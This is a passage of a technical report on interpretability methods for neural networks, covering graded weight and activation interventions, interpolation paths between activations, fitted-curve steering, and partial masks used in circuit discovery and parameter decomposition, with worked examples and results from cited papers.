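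For each setting, they chose one of the model's 40 layers and a share of its units, then multiplied each weight belonging to those units by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero. As the damage increased, correct answers fell from 96.5% to 0.6%, and the most common type of error changed. For 97.8% of 278 patients, at least one damaged model matched the patient's number of answers in six or more categories, within the normal variation between repeated tests. But that figure relies on the best match for each patient among 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds each. It was 55.8% when they used the median over seeds at each patient's best setting.

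In an earlier comparison on 81 patients, noise matched all seven categories for 36.5% of patients, while two methods that set the selected weights to zero did so for 26.5% and 6.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of noise to its more gradual damage. Another table in the same supplement lists the three figures as 64.3%, 44.9% and 35.5%, and the methods used different numbers of seeds (10, 6 and 9). Based on their descriptions, the two zeroing methods should be nearly equivalent, yet in the first set of figures they differ more from each other than the better one differs from noise. Noise also has an adjustable level, which zeroing lacks, so the search had more distinct damaged models to choose a match from.

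Neither adding noise to weights nor interpolating between activations is a partial version of setting weights to zero. Zeroing moves a weight by exactly its own size. In the main experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0 times the weight's size, and it reversed the sign of about 18% to 31% of the affected weights. As with activations, adding more noise doesn't bring the weights closer to any reference value. Multiplying the selected weights by 1 − α would more directly test whether partial removal matches patients better than complete removal.

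## Whether intermediate values are states the model ever enters

Scaling three heads to half their normal output may put GPT-2 small in a state that ordinary text never produces. Many points in the middle of response curves have the same problem, which is the basis of the main objection to graded interventions:

1. Activations from ordinary inputs fill only part of the space of possible activations.
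2. A mixture of two ordinary activations can fall outside that part.
3. Training shaped the later layers on ordinary activations, so their response to anything else may be arbitrary.
4. The middle of a response curve may therefore show how the network handles foreign input, and reveal little about how it uses the activation in practice.

Two accounts of how networks store information support the second premise. If activations are sums of features in superposition, with perhaps 100 active at a time, the midpoint of two unrelated activations can contain 200 features at half strength. If related activations lie along a curved surface, the straight line between two of them leaves that surface. The third premise is less certain, because networks often respond sensibly to inputs slightly unlike their training data. The plateaus described earlier suggest that later layers can respond to a slightly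 mixed activation much as they do to the real one near it.

Complete ablation faces the same objection. Zero often lies outside a component's normal range, and the mean of points on a ring lies at the ring's centre, where there may be no real activations. Even replacing part of an activation with real values can produce an unnatural whole. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for activations that fill a disc of radius r. Starting from (0, r) and taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. Half of that change gives (r/2, r), which is 1.12r from the centre, so the partial patch is closer to the real activations than the complete one. Intermediate values are more open to the objection than complete replacement only when the complete replacement is itself a real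 activation in a suitable context, as when a researcher patches a whole residual stream.

### Length and angle on a straight path

If two vectors of equal length are at an angle Ω to each other, their midpoint has only cos(Ω/2) times that length, which is 71% for vectors at right angles.

For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly on a ring. On an ideal circle with seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so their midpoint is only 22% of the radius from the center, compared with 90% for Monday and Tuesday. By contrast, moving Monday toward the mean of all seven days shrinks the radius but keeps the angle. At α = 0.5 the activation still points toward Monday at half the normal radius, and the direction disappears only at α = 1.

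There are two common ways to avoid the loss of length. A *norm-matched* path takes each point on the straight line and rescales it to the original length. *Spherical interpolation* turns the vector at a constant rate. For vectors *a* and *b* of length 1, it inserts

h(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) · a + sin(αΩ) · b] / sin Ω

*Lost in Interpolation* (2026) uses this formula in a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. When the two directions nearly coincide, sin Ω is close to zero, so the paper switches to a norm-matched blend. The table compares the three paths from Monday to Thursday, with the centre of the ring at zero.

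| α | Straight | Norm-matched | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% of radius, 12° | 100%, 12° | 100%, 39° |
| 0.5 | 22%, 77° | 100%, 77° | 100%, 77° |
| 0.75 | 54%, 143° | 100%, 143° | 100%, 116° |

The norm-matched and spherical paths pass through the same points at different strengths. If the output switches at 39°, the switch occurs at α = 0.25 on the spherical path and at α = 0.41 on the norm-matched one. Where a threshold falls on the α axis therefore depends partly on the choice of path.

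The usual argument for keeping the length fixed is that residual streams at the same layer have similar lengths on different inputs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports this for four models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports it for the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but the lengths varied much more in Gemma. The same paper found that an activation's direction was nearly enough to classify text by properties such as sentiment and toxicity, while its length alone was almost useless.

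However, when Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly toward a concept, they disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text least by making the vector 20% longer than the original rather than keeping its length fixed.

Preserving the length also doesn't keep an activation on the ring, because the ring is centred on the mean activation, not on zero. Suppose the mean has length 10 and the ring has a radius of 1, at right angles to the mean. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, the whole vector is only 0.5% shorter than at the ends. Scaling it back to its original length still leaves the weekday part at 22% of its normal radius. To control the radius, researchers have to measure it from the centre of the ring, as *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) does by steering to points defined around the average of the seven days.

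### Moving along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the residual stream at layer 28 over all prompts with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve, or *spline*, through these averages in the 64 dimensions along which the activations varied most. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. They moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

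On the curved path, the most probable answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between answers that are not neighbours. Near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

A flat ring would not by itself produce such jumps. If the days lay on a circle, the nearest day along the straight line from Monday to Thursday would change to Tuesday at α = 0.36, to Wednesday at 0.5 and to Thursday at 0.64. Tuesday and Wednesday would take up less of the line than of the arc, but they would still appear in order. The skips are easier to explain if the curve bends through many dimensions. In the extreme case, where all seven days are at right angles to one another, the midpoint of Monday and Thursday is closer to those two days than to any other.

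To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. They compared each output p with the closest distribution q on that curve, using

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum measures the overlap between the two distributions and equals 1 if they are identical. The paper's main text defines the score as an integral over the path, which would make it an average distance, but the appendix defines it as a sum over the 50 points. Only the appendix's definition is plausible, because an average distance of 13.49 for ages would mean an overlap of about one in a million. The typical overlaps in the last two columns are based on the score divided by 50.

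| Task | Score, straight | Score, curved | Overlap, straight | Overlap, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 98% | 99% |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 98% | 99% |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 87% | 95% |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 76% | 90% |

The curved path was more natural on every task, by an average factor of 2.8. But for weekdays and months, even the outputs on the straight path were close to ordinary ones at most intervention strengths. The score also ignores the order of outputs along the path, so the jumps and the unnatural outputs are separate findings. If the output stayed at Monday until halfway and then switched to Thursday, every point would match an ordinary output and the score would be near zero.

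The comparison is also confounded because the two interventions replaced different parts of the activation. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the entire vector with a mixture of averages, which also removed information specific to the prompt. The interventions differ even at α = 0 and α = 1, so comparing their outputs there would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in what was replaced. A fairer test would change the same part of the activation on both paths. One way to do this is the method in *Spokes, not a Ring*, which takes the difference between the target point and the average for the prompt's own day and adds it to the original activation, leaving everything else in place.

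### The right mean with the wrong spread

A straight path can also change a property that the researcher meant to hold constant. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They then took lists with means of 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, and moved the activations for the first in a straight line halfway toward those for the second. The mean of the output reached 500, as intended, but its standard deviation was much larger than 100. Moving along a spline through the activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100.

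Sarfati and colleagues describe the intervention as acting on last-layer activations, so only normalisation and the final matrix come after it. The result therefore can't be explained by later layers responding badly to unusual input. If the normalisation denominator is the same throughout, the logits at the midpoint are the average of the logits at the two ends. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, that average gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100.

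The extra spread must have another cause, possibly the shape of the tails of the model's distributions. In a normal distribution, the log-probability falls more and more steeply away from the mean. If it instead fell linearly on each side, averaging the two sets of logits would make every number between 300 and 700 equally likely. With a standard deviation of 100 at both ends, the standard deviation at the midpoint would then be about 174.

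The model also enters states of high uncertainty, with wide outputs, without any intervention. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list. The mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. The midpoint of the straight path is off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it might be close to an activation that the model produces just after a switch.

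The same could be true inside the ring of weekdays. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, the activations formed several rings, depending on the size of the number added. Moving around the first three rings kept the days in order, but the model's answers were less certain on each successive ring. An activation that has left one ring could therefore be near another. Distance to a large and varied sample of real activations would be a better test of whether an activation is natural than distance to one fitted curve.

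### When an unnatural activation matters

Grant and colleagues examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their ordinary distribution. They argue that this *divergence* is sometimes harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the product. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs together with the other coordinates' values.

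Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output does not affect a conclusion about the later layers as a whole, but it could invalidate a conclusion about one of those layers.

A divergence can be harmful if it switches on a unit that ordinary inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which an activation h of four numbers feeds three units:

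- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Class A has two ordinary activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a total of 0. The third unit is off for all four.

Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), makes the network classify both B activations as class A. The second B activation changes class through the first unit, which ordinary class A inputs also use. The first B activation changes class only through the third unit, so the patch produces the expected result by a route the network never normally takes.

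Adding the difference gradually gives the two cases different response curves. The total for the first B activation is ReLU(1.5α − 1), which is zero until α ≈ 0.67 and then rises. The total for the second is 0.25α, which is a straight line. A late rise doesn't prove that the route is unnatural, because ordinary units have thresholds too. To find out whether it is unnatural, a researcher has to record which units are on at each strength and compare them with the units that ordinary inputs switch on.

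Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations as a safeguard. This stops the first B activation from becoming class A, and they take that as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. But it also stops the second one, which used an ordinary unit. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a total of 0. The two activations themselves have totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and the network assigns both to class A but not their average. Using only mixtures of real activations therefore doesn't answer the objection.

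The harm may also appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the model with the first altered activation outputs class A until another input exceeds 0.75, and then outputs a third class, C. With ordinary activations, it would not output C while that input is below 1. Measuring the curve in several contexts makes a researcher more likely to notice such a change, but nobody can test every context.

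There is some evidence that divergence affects practical results. In small networks trained on synthetic data, Grant and colleagues learned which directions to patch using one set of classes, then tested them on another. Directions that had produced more divergent activations transferred less well, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

### How much a fitted curve assumes

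A curved path answers the objection only if the curve is right, and fitting one requires considerable prior knowledge. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the set of possible answers and assign every prompt to one of them. For letters and ages, they also supplied the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels and the choice between a closed and an open curve both matter.

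Fitting a curve through the average activation for each day can partly determine the result in advance, because each average comes from activations that already lead to that day as the answer. A curve through the averages for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday will probably produce those answers in that order. The evidence is the smooth change between the averages, where the fitting procedure had no data.

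The researcher does not entirely determine the calendar order. *Spokes, not a Ring* confirms that the shortest of the 360 possible closed routes through the seven averages visits the days in order.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of natural output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it, starting the search from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The paths for the other three tasks also moved toward the curve. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

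This is better evidence, because the search did not use the activation curve as a target. But it still relied on an ordered sequence of outputs and could change activations in only 32 dimensions, chosen from the task's own activations. For every task except weekdays, it also penalised activations whose length differed from a steady progression between the lengths at the two ends. This put straight paths at a disadvantage, because their activations get shorter toward the middle. Wurgaft and colleagues added the penalty to keep the search from drifting into a "high-norm shortcut". Such a shortcut suggests that unnatural activations can also produce natural outputs.

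They also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car climbs a hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two car positions, the frame predicted partway along showed the car blurred or in an ambiguous place, which is direct evidence of an incoherent state. They then calculated a probability for each position from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the resulting probability distributions, but this follows largely from how they defined the probabilities.

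Oozeer and colleagues tried to reduce the need for labels by learning the shape of the space from differences between outputs. On the same four tasks, their method gave more natural outputs than the straight path or the spline through averages for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural outputs for letters and ages. The method still needs the set of answer tokens, and because it is trained on output distances, it may have an advantage on a measure of output naturalness.

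It is also unclear whether a smooth surface exists. Oozeer and colleagues' data consist of separate clusters, with a few hundred facts per task and about 21 paraphrases of each, so they do not claim that there is one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope". Many patching experiments also have no obvious concepts between their endpoints. For example, there is no known series of names between "Mary" and "John" to fit a curve through.

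### What a straight path can still show

If two activations are close together, the choice of path may hardly matter. On the ideal ring, the curved route from Monday to Tuesday is only 3% longer than the straight one, while the route from Monday to Thursday is 38% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how models represent personas, uses the ratio of curved to straight length to predict when a curved path will help. The two paths nearly coincided for pairs with a low ratio, but for pairs with a high ratio the straight path crossed regions without any observed personas, where the model behaved incoherently. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that the output of Llama 3.1 8B changed smoothly when they interpolated between the averages for neighbouring days, such as Wednesday and Thursday.

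The effect of moving an activation from one endpoint to the other does not depend on the path, even if the path passes through unnatural values. But how integrated gradients divides that effect among the activation's coordinates can depend on the path, so a researcher who wants to credit particular coordinates still has to justify the path.

A straight path is also valid for studying the later layers as a function, such as measuring how large a disturbance they tolerate or testing whether they respond to a component at all. Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so the response curve along that line shows what the steering will do, whether or not the model would reach the same states by itself. The curve cannot show that the model passes through those states when it answers a question, or that a threshold on the line affects its ordinary behaviour.

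For some concepts, a researcher can check the middle of the curve against real inputs. In the number task, the researcher can run the model on lists with a mean of 500 and compare the activations and outputs with those halfway along the straight path. If the outputs match but the activations don't, the researcher can test whether the activations differ only in directions that the later layers don't use.

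## Partial masks on many components at once

The paths in the last section had a single strength at each point. Circuit searches instead give each component, or each connection between components, its own strength. Intermediate strengths help with the search but usually don't appear in the final circuit.

Papers on circuits represent these strengths with a *mask*, which has a number z for each component or edge. A value of 1 keeps the original activation and 0 replaces it, so z = 1 − α in this report's notation.

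### Why the search uses partial values

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges can form 2^32,491 different circuits, too many to test individually. Li and Janson point out that knowing one circuit's loss may not help predict another's, and that adding an edge can make a circuit worse. Scoring edges one at a time avoids searching through all these circuits but misses combined effects, such as the effect of removing both inputs to an OR unit.

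If each mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss has a derivative with respect to each value. A single backward pass computes all these derivatives, and gradient descent can then adjust the whole mask at once.

### One training step

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask over edges while leaving the model's weights fixed. Each step works as follows:

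1. Run the full model on a corrupted prompt and save every component's output. Run it on the matching clean prompt and save the final probabilities.
2. Draw a mask value z for each edge from a distribution that training adjusts.
3. Run the clean prompt again. Along each edge, send zy + (1 − z)ỹ, where y is the sending component's output in this run and ỹ is its saved corrupted output.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the full model's, and add a penalty for keeping too many edges.
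5. Run a backward pass and adjust the distributions to lower the total.

In the third step, every component receives a different mixture, so the model can no longer keep one running sum in the residual stream. The program has to store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory.

The penalty depends on the gap between a target sparsity t and the current sparsity s, the share of edges removed:

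λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training also adjusts the two coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, but to increase the penalty, so the pressure to remove edges grows as long as the mask falls short of the target. The target rises gradually from zero. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with masks on edges alone, so they added a mask for each component and multiplied it by the masks of the component's outgoing edges. This way, one value near zero removes many edges together.

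After training, researchers keep the edges whose mask value exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and fully replace the rest. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applies the same method but searches for the threshold that removes about 98% of the edges. An edge with a mask value of 0.3 could therefore be kept or replaced, depending on how large a circuit the researcher wants. Thresholding also doesn't guarantee that the remaining edges form an unbroken path from the model's input to its output.

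### Two meanings of a half-strength mask

A mask value of 0.5 can describe two different interventions. *Mixing* uses the average of the original and replacement activations in every run. *Random replacement* fully replaces the component's activation in half the runs, leaves it unchanged in the other half, and averages the outputs.

If the AND unit ReLU(x + y − 1) has both inputs at 1, replacement values of 0 and both masks at 0.5, mixing sets x = y = 0.5 and the output is 0. Random replacement leaves both inputs unchanged in a quarter of the runs. The output is 1 in those runs and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.25. For the OR unit min(1, x + y) with the same inputs, replacement values and masks, mixing gives 1 and random replacement averages 0.75.

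At other strengths, random replacement gives averages of (1 − α)² for AND and 1 − α² for OR. Mixing gives the sharp-cornered curves from earlier, ReLU(1 − 2α) and min(1, 2 − 2α). Under mixing, the smooth units xy and x + y − xy give the same curves that the sharp-cornered units give under random replacement.

With only one component, random replacement adds nothing to a binary test, because the average is always the straight line (1 − α)M(0) + αM(1), whatever the network computes. With several components, it adds information by sampling combinations that separate binary tests leave out, but it still doesn't show how the network responds to a partly changed activation.

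### The multilinear extension and the Shapley value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen described the average under random replacement in 1972, in work on how groups of players produce a joint payoff. Let v(S) be the output when the components in a set S keep their activations and all others take their replacement values. If component i stays with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the average output is

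F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of pᵢ for i in S) · (product of 1 − pᵢ for i not in S)

where the sum runs over all possible sets. This is the *multilinear extension* of v. It matches v when every probability is 0 or 1, and it is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed. With 20 components, the exact formula requires over a million runs, but a researcher can estimate F by averaging over randomly drawn sets.

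The slope of F with respect to pᵢ is the average effect of switching component i from fully replaced to fully kept while the other components vary at random. Owen showed that averaging this slope along the line where all the probabilities are equal gives the *Shapley value*:

Shapley value of i = ∫₀¹ (slope of F with respect to pᵢ at p₁ = … = pₙ = t) dt

The Shapley value divides a total among contributors. Each component's share is the change in output when it joins, averaged over all orders in which the components can be added. To see why the integral gives the same answer, let each component join at a random time between 0 and 1. When component i joins at time t, each of the others has already joined with probability t, so the expected change is the slope of F at that point.

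Mixing activations doesn't generally give this value. For example, in min(1, 2x + y), either input alone is enough for full output. The two inputs are interchangeable when they can only be on or off, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If mixing raises both together from 0 to 1, the output reaches 1 when they reach 1/3. Until then, the slope is 2 for x and 1 for y, so integrated gradients assigns them 2/3 and 1/3. Mixing gives x more credit because x has a stronger effect at partial values, which complete replacement never uses.

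The two methods agree if the output is linear in each mask value when the others stay fixed, as in the function xy. Transformers generally don't meet this condition.

### Gates that can be exactly on or off

Li and Janson warn that when a mask is trained by mixing alone, its values tend to settle at whatever intermediate size gives a low loss, instead of moving to 0 or 1.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed *hard-concrete gates* in 2018 as a way to prune networks by gradient descent. Each gate draws a random number, shifts it by a learned amount, squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The clipping allows a gate to be exactly 0 (off) or 1 (on), values that a smooth squashing function never reaches. A gate with a learned shift of zero usually gives a partial value, while a large positive shift makes it almost always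 1 and a large negative shift makes it almost always 0.

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced trained masks to interventions on language models. The developers of ACDC also tried masks on whole components, but these performed worse than ACDC's search. Edge Pruning puts hard-concrete gates on edges, so a circuit can keep a head but drop most of its connections.

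Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates. All the circuits left out about 96.6% of the edges, and the test sentences were not used to find the circuits.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
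| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit of this size. Its running time hardly grew because the number of training steps stayed the same. The three methods performed much more similarly on simpler tasks with one template or only two likely answers.

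Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating Boolean expressions. The circuit answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Although their accuracy was similar, the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the questions.

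### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson developed *uniform gradient sampling* from random replacement. They give each edge a probability θ of being in the circuit and minimise the expected loss over the resulting random circuits. This expected loss is a multilinear extension, so it is linear in each θ when the others are fixed. Its minimum over any one θ is therefore reached at 0 or 1, so intermediate probabilities cannot give a lower expected loss than the best on/off circuit.

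The slope with respect to an edge's θ is the average effect of switching that edge fully on or off. Measuring it separately for thousands of edges would take too many runs. Li and Janson also tried estimating all the slopes from the same random circuits, by comparing, for each edge, the runs that included it with the runs that left it out. The estimates were poor because most of their variation came from the other edges.

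The solution uses the identity behind integrated gradients. If one edge's mask value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and every other edge is fully on or off, the average gradient with respect to that value exactly equals the effect of changing it from 0 to 1. The partial values therefore help estimate the effects of complete replacement.

The method gives partial values to several edges at once, so one run yields many estimates. Each edge is partial with probability θ(1 − θ), and the remaining probability is split between fully on and fully off so that the edge's mask value still averages θ. At θ = 0.5, an edge is partial in 25% of draws, fully on in 37.5% and fully off in 37.5%. At θ = 0.99, it is partial in only about 1%.

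The estimate is no longer exact when several edges are partial. When x and y are each on with probability 0.5, switching either one on raises min(1, 2x + y) by 0.5 on average. Uniform gradient sampling gives 0.5 for x but 0.44 for y, because x is sometimes partial when the method measures y's effect. Li and Janson start training at θ = 0.73, where about a fifth of all edges, or 6,400 in GPT-2 small, are partial in each draw. This error is therefore probably largest early in training and shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

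In the Mary and John task with counterfactual replacement, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest comparable ACDC circuit had about twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also found better circuits than hard-concrete gates at every size, for four kinds of reference value and on a second task about comparing years. Edge Pruning did no better than Li and Janson's own version of hard-concrete gates. As a control, they drew random circuits of 400 to 500 edges for the Mary and John task. These circuits had an average divergence of 4.26, compared with 0.19 for an optimised circuit.

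Li and Janson suggest that hard-concrete gates also work mainly because they sample gradients at many partial values, which roughly approximates the effect of switching an edge. The original explanation emphasised the penalty on the number of active gates. The better results from even sampling fit Li and Janson's account, although the two methods differ in other details.

### Scaling activations without rounding

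Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, train partial values and keep them. They multiply each chosen activation by 1 + βa, where a is a number learned for that activation and β is a setting shared by all. When β = 1, a = −0.5 halves the activation, a = −1 removes it, and positive values of a amplify it. Changing β to −1 reverses the direction of every change.

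Their training objective has three parts. The first rewards a higher logit for the correct answer when β = 1 and for a chosen wrong answer when β = −1. The second penalizes changes in the probabilities of other tokens. The third keeps the learned numbers small with an *L1 penalty*, the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many of them to nearly zero.

Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling activations with learning a whole steering vector for each location. For the residual stream of GPT2-XL on a 19-token prompt, scaling needs 912 learned numbers, while steering vectors need about 1.46 million. Across many training settings, the two methods offered similar trade-offs between changing the answer and leaving other tokens alone, and scaling usually changed fewer numbers. But in one setting on questions about capital cities, scaling missed the required logit changes by an average of 1.57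 on test prompts, compared with 0.12 for steering vectors.

The learned numbers measure how much scaling each component helps control the answer, not how much the model needs that component. Each number has to work for both signs of β. If removing a head changes the answer but amplifying it has no effect because a later component is already saturated, the head helps with only half of the objective. It could receive a small value even though the model depends on it.

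### Masks on pieces of weights

The methods described so far find one good mask for a task. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead requires that every mask in a range work, and it applies the masks to pieces of the model's weights.

They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. There can be more of these pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that they can represent features in superposition. A small network predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. Training then multiplies the piece by a random mask value

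m = g + (1 − g)r

with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact, one with g = 0.3 gets a value between 0.3 and 1, and one with g = 0 can get any value at all.

The output has to stay close to the original model's under these random masks. A penalty pushes every g toward zero, and another term keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. Multiplying a piece by m also multiplies its contribution to the matrix's output by m, so masking a single piece is the same as moving one part of an activation toward zero.

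In terms of response curves, g is 1 minus the length of the plateau. A piece with g = 0.4 can lose up to 60% of its strength without changing the output, even when the other pieces are also reduced in any permitted combination. Causal importance therefore depends on how much of a piece can be removed before the output starts to change, not on how much the output changes at full removal.

If one piece of a network adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both has no effect, so a circuit search could drop the pair. But stochastic parameter decomposition has to keep both, because removing or weakening only one changes the output.

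The method almost perfectly recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. In one model, which stored five features in two dimensions, the learned pieces pointed in the same directions as the true weights and had 99.3% of their length. With an earlier method, which estimated importance with gradients, the pieces had about 90% of the length.

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses gradient ascent to look for permitted masks that change the output as much as possible, and trains the pieces so that the output changes little under those masks. This version was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 had importance above zero at each token position.

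Attacking the resulting pieces with 20 steps of gradient ascent produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. The divergence rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 25.3 with 160. Some permitted masks therefore destroy the model's behaviour, so low importance does not guarantee that a piece can be safely weakened in every combination with others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable.

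### What a trained mask value measures

An edge's mask value depends on the penalty as well as on the edge's importance. Suppose weakening an edge to mask value z adds (1 − z)² to the loss, and the penalty is λz. The total is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so the mask value is 0.9 when λ = 0.2 and 0.5 when λ = 1, even though the edge does the same thing in both cases.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey saw this in a toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. With the right penalty, each function had one important piece in the first weight matrix. When the penalty was too weak, many pieces appeared important for the same function, and when it was too strong, even the correct pieces had importance values far below 1. Stoehr and colleagues likewise report that their learned numbers move farther from zero with a weaker penalty, longer training or a larger required logit difference.

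The form of the penalty, as well as its size, affects how important each input appears. For the OR unit min(1, x + y), importance values of (1, 0) and (½, ½) both guarantee full output under every permitted mask. A penalty that adds up the values gives 1 for both, so it favours neither. Adding up their squares gives 1 and 0.5, which favours splitting the importance between the two inputs, while adding up their square roots gives 1 and 1.41, which favours assigning it all to one.

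Mixing can also find solutions that no on/off circuit has. Suppose one edge adds 2 to an output, another subtracts 1, and the correct total is 1. A mask can drop the second edge and keep the first at half strength, which gives exactly 1 and is penalized less than keeping both. But rounding the first edge's mask value up or down changes the output to 2 or 0. Random replacement doesn't reward this solution, because every run produces either 2 or 0.

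The 2026 language model shows how much rounding can matter in practice. The table gives its average next-token loss when its pieces are multiplied by different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Mask | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
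| Random values between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| g itself | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Rounding every nonzero value up lowers the loss from 2.99 to 2.94, while rounding at 0.5 raises it to 3.02. The pieces with an importance of 0.5 or less therefore make a small but measurable contribution together. Random masks give a lower loss than any of the rounded ones, partly because a piece with g = 0 still keeps half its strength on average. The loss is 0.13 higher than the original model's with random masks, and 0.23 higher when the pieces with g = 0 are removed completely. A good result with partial masks therefore understates how much removing the pieces raises the loss.

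Rounding matters less when training has already pushed the values close to 0 or 1. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a few edges finished there, so the threshold made little difference. With hard-concrete gates, many edges still had intermediate values after 10,000 training batches, but Li and Janson found that adding these edges to the circuit generally didn't affect its performance. Their intermediate values probably reflected a lack of influence on the loss more than medium importance.

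An edge can also get a mask value of zero even though the model uses it. If two edges can each do the same job, training may keep either one and set the other's mask to zero. To check for this, a researcher can force the kept edge off and repeat the search. If the new circuit includes the other edge and performs as well, that edge got a zero the first time only because the circuit already had a substitute for it.
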